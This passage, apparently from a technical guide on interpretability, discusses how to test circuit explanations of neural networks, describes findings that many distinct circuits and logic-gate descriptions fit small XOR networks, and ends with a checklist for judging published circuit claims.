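The path predicts the first three well but greatly overestimates the effect of the hands. Perhaps the model can infer washing from the splashing water, which the path doesn't show. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring the average error as well as the correlation between predicted and actual effects. The rank correlation here looks good at 0.8, but the average error of 0.6 reflects the overestimate for the hands.

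The test should also include edits that should have no effect, since a path that predicts a drop for every edit will often be right by accident. The predictions should also cover clips unlike those used to trace the path. For example, a path traced on clips of swimmers in pools could be tested on a clip of a swimmer in a river.

People can also make the predictions. Barez and colleagues propose comparing how well people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. If viewers correctly guess the effect of an edit 70% of the time with the path and 65% without it, they have learned little from the path, even if it looks clear.

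### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one path may pass the standard tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search almost completely. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers switched off every combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

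They then looked for ways to describe each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activity is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activity above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. In a video model, the same ambiguity would let one analyst call a unit "hands or water" and another call it "hands and water".

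Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons whose activity matched its steps under interventions. They tested only two candidates and found 159 perfect matches in the XOR network, including some for each algorithm.

These results have two possible readings. One is that the model has several ways to produce the answer. In y = min(1, a + b), for instance, the circuits {a} and {b} both work because the units are redundant, and listing both describes the model correctly. This reading fits a further experiment, in which the researchers trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, as expected if the extra tasks used up spare capacity.

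The tests may instead be too weak to justify calling any one circuit the explanation. Redundancy can't explain how a single neuron can be described as both OR and AND, since its activity is the same under both descriptions. The test for a circuit is also lenient. A circuit has to give the right answers when everything else is switched off, but it needn't work as it does in the intact network. Some of the 85 circuits may include idle neurons or depend on effects of switching off the rest.

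Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, size didn't single out one explanation, and they question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node. They consider stricter criteria more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify what it leaves out.

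They also describe the pragmatic position that several explanations can coexist as long as each lets people predict and control the model. In a dispute over language models, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argued that some interventions work by activating dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Part of the reply was that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

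It is not known how far the findings apply to large models. In networks trained on a single gate, the median number of circuit descriptions grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, although larger networks also have more combinations to count. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones were tiny but had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

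A method can also be certified as stable and still miss a feature that could replace one it returns. For example, when either a or b is enough, a search that always tries to remove a before b will return {b} for every set of clips.

If other paths pass the same tests, "the model uses this path" is too strong, and it is sensible to make a more limited claim. "Every sufficient path found contains the water unit" and "the model needs at least one of these two hand units" can both be true even when there are alternative paths. To support such claims, researchers need to repeat the search in different orders, then list the units that all results share and those that can replace one another. Żukowska and colleagues' repeated searches on an image transformer also support limiting the claim, since about a third of the links recurred in nearly every run.

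### A checklist for a published path

| What to look for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Removal of the path | The evidence shows only that the units were active, or covers single units but no groups |
| The path running alone | The whole network ran on a masked clip instead |
| A score with a floor | The path's logit appears as a share of the full logit, so an empty path would also score |
| Random paths for comparison | There are none, or they differ from the path in size, layers or activity |
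| A suitable replacement for removed units | Many units on the path are inactive when the whole model runs |
| Agreement with the model | The path is much more accurate than the model it should explain |
| Clips of other classes | The path gives its own class for almost any clip |
| A model with randomised weights | The overlays and names stay much the same |
| Cut links | The researchers removed units but drew conclusions about the arrows between them |
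| New clips | The same clips selected and tested the path |
| Other seeds and thresholds | Only one setting appears, or the researchers chose it for its readable picture |
| Predictions made in advance | Every explanation of an edit came after its result |
| A search for alternatives | The text refers to "the" circuit after a single search |
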